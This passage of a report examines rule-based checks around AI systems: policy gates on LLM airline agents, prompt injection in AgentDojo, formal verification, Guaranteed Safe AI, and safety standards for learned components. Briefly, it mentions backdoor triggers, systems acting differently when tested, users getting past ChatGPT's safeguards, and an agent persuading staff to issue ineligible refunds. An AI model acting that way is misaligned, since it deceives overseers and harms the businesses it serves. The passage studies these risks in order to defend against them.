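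*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes a gate for the airline tasks, where the booking software doesn't enforce its own cancellation rules. A language model translated the policy into 16 rules in a single step, and the rules gave the expected result in 32 of 33 hand-written tests. The gate blocked 33 requests, including 14 cancellations that the policy didn't allow. The share of conversations with a wrongful change to a booking fell by 19 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 30), and the share of tasks completed correctly rose by 15 points (4 to 26).

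Blocking actions can help an agent complete more tasks. *NOMOS* (2026), which also tests gates on these tasks, explains that the benchmark compares the final database with the correct one. An agent that cancels the wrong booking has therefore already failed, while a blocked agent can still find a permitted solution. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) also reports higher task success with a few short checks written in Python, but *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) measured similar gates and found no significant effect.

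Rules can also block many legitimate tasks. In another benchmark, AgentDojo, attackers hide instructions in the data that an agent reads. *NOMOS* reports that its gate reduced success on legitimate tasks by up to 76 percentage points where those tasks had the same structure as an attack. For example, a user may ask an agent to pay a bill that arrived by email, and an attacker may send an email with a false account number. A rule against paying accounts named in emails would block both payments.

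Task success can fall even when the gate blocks no legitimate work. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) separates successes in which the agent followed the policy from those in which it broke the policy along the way. Suppose an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks but breaks a rule in 15 of those 60. If a gate turns those 15 into failures, success drops from 60 to 45, but the agent still completes 45 tasks within the rules, as before. The 76-point loss in *NOMOS* is more serious because it concerns tasks that the agent should have been able to complete.

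### Where the check itself depends on learning

All three systems apply their rules exactly, but each relies on a learned translation at some point.

| System | Learned step | Exact step | Example of an error that can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEDIC | extracts the dose, frequency and other components | applies the five stopping rules | "weekly" becomes "daily" |
| Automated Reasoning checks | translates the policy and every question and answer | solver tests whether the answer follows | a year's absence disappears from the months of service |
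| Gate on agent actions | translates the policy | compares each request with the rules and the database | the translated policy lacks a rule |

The gate has an important advantage because a request to refund $80 already has a precise form, so a program can check the amount without interpreting any language. Engineers can translate the policy once, review the result and keep it unchanged. With enough review, they might be able to argue that the checker is very likely to be perfect, as Littlewood and Rushby's bound requires.

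That argument does not apply to Automated Reasoning checks as a whole, because every new question needs a new translation. Even with perfect rules, the checker can fail by mistranslating the next sentence. Its guarantee depends mainly on the translation being correct, and the evidence for that is only statistical.

A gate loses some of its advantage when a rule depends on the conversation. If an airline refunds tickets for illness, the agent has to decide whether the customer's message describes an illness and pass the gate a yes or no. The gate can check that the field contains "yes", but not whether the agent understood the message. The airline could require a medical certificate in the database instead, though someone would still have to check it.

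### Language models as authors of specifications

Byron Cook, who founded Amazon's automated reasoning group, says in El Español's *El futuro de la inteligencia artificial es neurosimbólico, no estadístico* that defining what to prove has always been by far the hardest part of formal verification. Language models can now read documents and draft these definitions as logical formulas. Cook considers the drafts imperfect but good enough to make formal verification more accessible.

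The time saved can be considerable. For *Soteria* (2026), another system that enforces rules on agents, researchers translated the policies of three benchmarks into rules in a few hours each. They spent most of that time reading the policies and checking the generated rules. When they later examined their results, they still found that some rules were wrong and others were missing.

Policies written for people are often ambiguous. The airline policy that An and colleagues studied offers a possible refund if a flight leaves at least five hours late, but doesn't make clear whether passengers who took the flight can claim it. It also states that passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated get no refund, and lists exceptions much later. The first translation treated both the no-refund rule and its exceptions as absolute, so a passenger who had been denied boarding was both entitled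 and not entitled to a refund, and the solver reported the case as impossible.

The solver could find this error because the two rules contradicted each other. It cannot find a missing rule this way, since an omission creates no contradiction. The first version of the leave policy, for example, was consistent. Somebody who knows what the policy should mean has to notice the gap, which becomes hard for long documents. Amazon's system produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables from 274 pages of text. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each rule would need about 49 hours, not counting the time to consider how the rules interact.

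Several systems try to find errors by generating more than one draft. In *NeuroSTAR* (2026), several generators each write a formula in temporal logic, and a program compares what the formulas mean and uses the differences to guide the generators towards agreement. It reached 96.4% and 100% accuracy on two strictly filtered datasets, but the researchers had removed 48.43% of the benchmark data before the evaluation because of ambiguities and inconsistencies. The scores therefore apply to unusually clear sentences, while a company would also have to handle the unclear parts of its policy.

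The main obstacle in applying NeuroSTAR to driving law was vocabulary, because a formula can refer only to basic facts that the system has a term for. For a rule about giving way "where necessary", engineers would first have to decide which measurable facts make giving way necessary. Defining "blocked" for a car waiting behind a delivery van poses the same difficulty, and a better translation model does not remove it.

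*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends using language models to draft specifications but not trusting them to validate the result. Other checks should establish that a draft has correct syntax and consistent types, that its conditions can all be true together, that each part traces back to a requirement, and that it matches the system's observed behaviour. The last two checks are the most useful for finding missing rules, because they can reveal a requirement with no matching formula or harmful behaviour that the specification permits.

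*Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) describes a workflow in which AI agents translate a program, its documentation and the property a developer cares about into a formal language, where a conventional tool can attempt a proof. The paper cautions that this is not a proof about the original program, because not all the translations have been formally verified. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) introduces tools intended to reduce the work of correcting draft policies, and notes that the quality of the results depends on how well the customer has defined the policy.

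### Guarantees for general AI systems

The most ambitious proposal would extend this approach from refunds to the safety of highly capable, general AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, calls for AI systems that come with a quantitative safety guarantee. Dalrymple worked at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which set up the Safeguarded AI programme to develop this kind of approach.

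The guarantee needs three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of a violation, that other people can check. If nobody knows which of several world models $w$ in a set $W$ is correct, one form of the guarantee is

$$\max_{w\in W} P_w(\text{violation})\le\varepsilon.$$

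The probability of a violation must be at most $\varepsilon$ even under the least favourable model. If one model gives a risk of 0.1% and another gives 2%, the developers can claim only that the risk is at most 2%.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in very capable systems. Testers may miss a dangerous behaviour, and an attacker could build in a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard to find. A system might recognise that it is being tested and behave differently afterwards. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got around its safety measures within a day. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. In the 1870s, about a quarter of bridges collapsed within a decade, and better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

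The comparison with bridges supports the use of theory, but bridge engineers had a much easier world to model. For the customer-service gate, the world model is a database and a list of what each tool does to it, and the specification might be that nobody receives an ineligible refund. A proof seems feasible here. But if the agent can also send emails, it could persuade an employee to issue the refund by hand, so the world model would have to predict how people respond to persuasion. Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification, which would include a refund issued this way.

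They answer part of this objection by allowing for uncertainty. Developers can use many world models instead of one, and make each cautious by including more possible outcomes than will really occur. This works well when the extra outcomes are limited, as with the gusts of wind in a drone's safety filter. But if the model has to allow for any reaction by any person, almost every email could lead to harm, so the AI could do very little. The shield for the water tank failed for the same reason when its model included the possibility that the valve would jam open forever.

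A second objection concerns the specification, since a rule that an AI must never harm anyone needs formal definitions of harm and of causing it. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that neither is easy to formalise in general. They point to existing theoretical proposals and suggest defining harm separately for particular contexts, or using several specifications at once, some of them possibly learned. Context-specific definitions seem the most promising, since engineers already write them for aircraft separation and following distances. A learned specification would bring back the original problem, because the standard for judging the AI would also rest on statistical evidence.

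Critics could also object that a guarantee based on a doubtful world model might create more confidence than it deserves. Dalrymple and colleagues can reply that test results are conditional too, and that powerful AI is likely to change the conditions it was tested under. Others can at least examine the assumptions that a conditional guarantee lists. But for an AI that interacts freely with people, nobody yet has a method for showing that the world model includes every important way the AI could cause harm.

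## What standards and regulators accept as compensation

Safety engineers have an established procedure for deciding how reliable a protective function must be and for dividing that requirement among several devices. Companies that use learned components have to fit them into this procedure. Standards committees and regulators are still working out how much a conventional device around the component can reduce the evidence they require about the component itself.

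### Dividing a safety demand

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for safety functions that depend on electronics and software. Engineers estimate how likely and how severe a hazard is, decide what risk is tolerable, and work out how reliable the protection must be. They express this required reliability as a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. For a function needed at most once a year, SIL 1 means it fails on between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 demands. Each further level is ten times stricter. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2021) applies this framework to the control systems of machines that people cannot carry while working.

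Suppose a robot arm stacks crates in a fenced cell that has an opening for pallets. About once a year somebody walks in while the arm is moving, and the engineers assume that without protection every such entry would cause a serious injury. The company tolerates one such injury in 4,000 years, so the protection may fail on at most 1 in 4,000 entries, which corresponds to SIL 3.

Two devices can stop the arm. A light curtain, a row of light beams across the opening, cuts the power when something interrupts a beam. A camera with a neural network detects people and stops the arm when it sees one. The engineers can divide the demand in several ways.

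| What counts as protection | Network may miss | Light curtain may miss | Test entries without a miss needed for the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light curtain only | no limit | 1 in 4,000 | none |
| Both | 1 in 20 | 1 in 200 | about 60 |
| Network only | 1 in 4,000 | not fitted | about 12,000 |

The last column follows from the rule of three. When both devices are used, the light curtain makes the safety requirement on the network 200 times weaker, provided that the two fail independently. The requirement on the whole system stays the same. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety that the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces unchanged, states that the level of safety a system needs does not depend on whether it uses AI.

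The calculation also assumes one entry a year. If the factory layout changed and someone went through the opening every day, the same devices would allow about one injury every 11 years.

### What counts as independent

Both devices may stop the arm through the same power switch. If that switch fails on 1 in 1,000 demands, the total failure rate is about 1 in 800, five times the limit. The switch's own failure rate therefore has to be below the limit, with some margin, however the engineers divide the rest of the allowance.

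IEC 61508 also limits how much credit engineers can gain by combining devices. Each element of a safety function has a level for its protection against design faults. Two sufficiently independent elements of the same level can together count as at most one level higher. A level 1 network and a level 2 light curtain would therefore not reach level 3 as parts of one safety function, because both would need to be level 2. This holds even though their failure rates multiply to 1 in 4,000. The engineers could instead present them as two separate protective systems, but they would have to justify that separation to the assessor.

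The assessor must also be independent. The SIL determines how independent, according to course slides from the University of Bremen.

### The safety bag and AI in IEC 61508

The first edition of IEC 61508 recognised the safety bag, the kind of rule-based checker used in ELEKTRA, as a software technique. The 2010 edition calls it a diverse monitor and lists two versions, one that runs on a separate computer and one that runs on the same computer as the function it monitors, provided the monitor and the function are independent.

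*Diverse Monitor Techniques in Functional Safety*, a page by the safety consultancy Risknowlogy, describes how a monitor can be independent of the system it checks when both share a computer. Engineers write a separate specification for the monitor, build it with a different programming language and tools, and run it in a separate partition of the computer. The monitor checks whether the system is safe, not whether its output is correct. Risknowlogy considers this approach credible for SIL 2 to 4.

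The 2010 edition lists AI in the same table only as a way to correct faults, and does not recommend it at SIL 2 or above. According to TR 5469, this entry and the one on software that reconfigures itself during operation are both under review for future editions. The second entry would affect robots that keep learning. Developers cannot rely on a more favourable rule until the revision is finished.

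IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2024) extends its guidance on proofs, covering mathematical and logical techniques for establishing exact properties of software. These techniques suit a short checking program much better than a neural network.

A good service record is harder to use. The first edition's overview of techniques (IEC, 2000) accepted field experience as one measure against faults if a component had run unchanged in ten systems in different applications, for at least 100,000 hours and one year. By the rule of three, even a failure-free record of that length is too short to demonstrate SIL 1 in continuous operation, which requires fewer than 1 failure per 100,000 hours. Retraining a network would also break the condition that the component run unchanged.

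According to the same guidance, service hours without a hardware failure do not show that a self-test routine works, because the routine has never had a fault to detect. Service hours also do not show that a checker works if it has never had to intervene.

Railways are keeping AI further from safety functions. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* describes a draft amendment to EN 50716, the European standard for railway software. The amendment would acknowledge AI's potential in areas that are not safety-critical, give examples, and clarify that the standard's table of software techniques does not strictly apply to support tools.

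### Technology classes and usage levels

TR 5469 provides the most detailed scheme for deciding what evidence a learned component needs. It classifies AI technology by how well engineers can assess it:

- Class I: existing safety standards are sufficient.
- Class II: existing standards cover part of the assessment, and known additional methods can cover the rest.
- Class III: no known set of methods is sufficient.

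One product can contain components of different classes. The software library that runs a neural network may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

A separate scale describes how the system uses the AI. The robot cell could include all of these uses.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in the robot cell |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | can make decisions in a safety-related system | the network's stop command counts towards the 1 in 4,000 |
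| A2 | works in that system without making its decisions | a network looks for signs that the light curtain is failing |
| B1 and B2 | serves only during development | an AI tool helps engineers write or test the stop program |
| C | can affect the safety function indirectly | a network warns people away, so the light curtain has to act less often |
| D | cannot affect the safety function | a network plans the arm's movements behind fixed limits |

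For levels A1 to C, the committee knew of no adequate methods for Class III technology. At level D, existing safety standards apply to every class. The largest concession in TR 5469 is therefore that a network nobody knows how to assess can be acceptable if the outer layer is strong enough. Level D is also the only level where the network may continue learning during operation.

Level D requires engineers to separate the network from the safety function and control the network's behaviour. In the robot cell, this takes more than a separate computer. If people walk at 1.6 m/s and the arm needs 0.5 seconds to stop, the light curtain must be at least 0.8 metres from the arm's reach. If the network moves the arm so fast that it needs 0.8 seconds to stop, the distance must be about 1.3 metres. A network that can set the speed freely can therefore make the light curtain ineffective even when the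 curtain works perfectly, so engineers would have to limit the speed outside the network.

TR 5469 describes three kinds of protection around a learned component: a conventional backup, a supervisor that keeps actions within safe limits, and several learned components that vote. The committee preferred a robust architecture to merely improving the AI, but warned that overly simple limits can make the AI behave like the limiter, which removes the reason for using AI.

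A monitor may itself be a neural network if the developers can justify its independence. TR 5469 suggests using different teams, labelling rules, training data and sensors, and simulation to demonstrate that redundant networks have no common failures. These measures probably help, but they don't reduce testing much. To show directly that two networks miss the same person on at most 1 in 4,000 entries, developers need 12,000 entries without a shared miss, as many as they would need to show the same rate for one network.

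Knowledge built into the network is harder to get accepted than a protective layer outside it. SafeTRANS's *Roadmap on Foundations for Safety and Explainability of AI based Safety-Critical Applications* (2023) lists the "certified integration of prior knowledge" as an open research problem. Researchers prepared the roadmap with input from companies including Bosch, Siemens and Volkswagen. Developers can build some physical equations into a network, but the contributors knew of no general way to guarantee that the finished system follows the physics when its full description is unknown.

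TR 5469 is guidance, and the certification company Nemko points out that it does not assign specific SIL figures to AI, so an engineer cannot look up how many levels a light curtain lowers the SIL required of the AI component.

ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. They proposed it because existing general safety standards do not fully cover AI, according to BSI, the British standards body. The first part will set requirements for AI inside safety functions and for conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI (*Artificial intelligence*, project page of DIN, the German standards body). Engineers are meant to use it together with existing safety standards. The part with examples was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026 (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence*).

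### Road vehicles

ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, has an explicit rule for dividing a safety requirement between elements of a system. It grades requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers can split a level D requirement between two sufficiently independent elements, for example into B and B or into C and A. They can also assign all of level D to one element and develop the other under ordinary quality management. In principle, a learned planner could be the second element if a checker carried the whole requirement. But if the checker and the planner rely on the same neural network to detect obstacles, they are not independent and the split is invalid.

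ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance for AI in cars. The scope in ISO's *Road vehicles* covers architectural measures to control and mitigate failures, along with safety requirements, data quality, testing, and evidence for the safety argument for the whole system. Architecture is therefore one part of that argument, and the scope contains no general exemption for a component behind a protective layer. ISO has registered a project, ISO 8800-2, for general requirements on AI safety in vehicles. Later parts can add detail for specific methods such as machine learning.

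### Aviation and nuclear power

Aviation has the clearest support for runtime assurance. ASTM F3269, a voluntary industry standard, describes how an applicant can use a runtime assurance architecture to show an aviation authority that an aircraft with complex functions stays within safe limits. Much of the safety argument can then rest on the architecture's monitor and backup, although the standard does not replace the authority's approval.

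The European regulator EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration have also published guidance on learning assurance, which covers how developers train and verify the learned component. SAE and EUROCAE, two aerospace standards bodies, were still developing a joint process standard for AI in aircraft in 2026, according to Grosvenor and colleagues. Under these efforts, developers are expected to provide evidence about the component as well as protection around it, so the monitor does not replace the work on training data and testing.

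EASA began to turn its guidance into rule proposals in 2025, but these are not binding until the authorities adopt them. Its AI roadmap counts knowledge-based and hybrid systems as AI, along with machine learning. A company therefore cannot assume that adding rules to a network exempts the combined system from the AI guidance. Under this definition, even a rule-based expert system like ELEKTRA's safety bag might count as AI.

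Grosvenor and colleagues report that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in its 2024 gap assessment, expects physics-based models to be used in safety-significant roles. The commission lists risks that include changes in operating conditions, rare inputs, and the lack of a reliable way to judge whether an output is correct.

Grosvenor and colleagues overstate their case when they write in their abstract that nuclear, aviation and national-security guidance "now requires" learned models to work under rules and validated physics. Their sources include a proposed rule, concept papers, roadmaps and an unfinished standard, and they later acknowledge that the sources differ in status and do not form a single certification regime. They also develop a product based on this design, so they have an interest in presenting it as mandatory.

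The status of a document determines how much weight an engineer can give it. Even a finished standard is usually voluntary until a law, a regulator or a contract requires it.

| Document | Status in October 2026 | Can an outer layer lower the demand on the learned component? |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | standard in force, under revision | yes, but combining elements within one function gains at most one level |
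| ISO 26262 | standard in force | yes, down to ordinary quality management |
| ASTM F3269 | voluntary industry standard | yes, by bounding the behaviour of the complex function |
| TR 5469 | guidance | yes, most clearly at level D, but without SIL figures |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | voluntary specification | its scope covers architectural measures but states no reduction |
| TS 22440 | draft | not settled |
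| EASA and FAA learning assurance | guidance, with EASA rule proposals | evidence on the component is still expected |
| NRC gap assessment | regulatory assessment, not a rule | no stated reduction |

### Whether evidence about the network is still necessary

The National Academies want evidence about the learned component even if the rest of the system compensates for its errors. They find that current components fall short of safety-critical standards, and that developers must redesign them to keep a verified level of accuracy throughout the operational domain. They also want a separate team to check the component with data it collects itself. But they accept that the accuracy target depends partly on what it takes to handle errors elsewhere in the system. On this view, an outer layer can lower the target, but developers must still verify that the component meets it. The National Academies'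 report is advice for engineers and research funders and has no legal force.

The robot cell shows why they insist on accuracy in every kind of situation. Suppose 1 in 200 people who enter crawls under the lowest beam of the light curtain, and the curtain detects everyone else. The network meets its target by missing only 1 in 20 people overall, but it has never learned to recognise someone crawling. Both devices then miss the same 1 in 200 people, which is 20 times the permitted rate. The network could still pass a test of about 60 entries, because probably none would involve crawling. Engineers would have to test crawling separately or add a pressure mat, which does not depend on a person's posture.

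The opposing view is that safety should rest on the outer layer because the evidence about the network will never be good enough. The National Academies themselves give this view some support by finding that a component's validity depends on assumptions about unfamiliar inputs that nobody can check before deployment. Assessors who insisted on full evidence for a Class III network would have to reject it even behind a light curtain that meets the entire demand.

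The disagreement matters less when the outer layer can meet the whole safety requirement by itself. A light curtain can do this in the robot cell because it only has to detect that something has crossed a line. If it meets the 1 in 4,000 limit alone and the network cannot interfere with it, the network's error rate affects productivity but not this hazard. A car has no equally simple sensor that reliably distinguishes a pedestrian from a harmless plastic bag, so its perception network remains part of the safety function. Its developers therefore have to supply evidence about the network as well as the checker.
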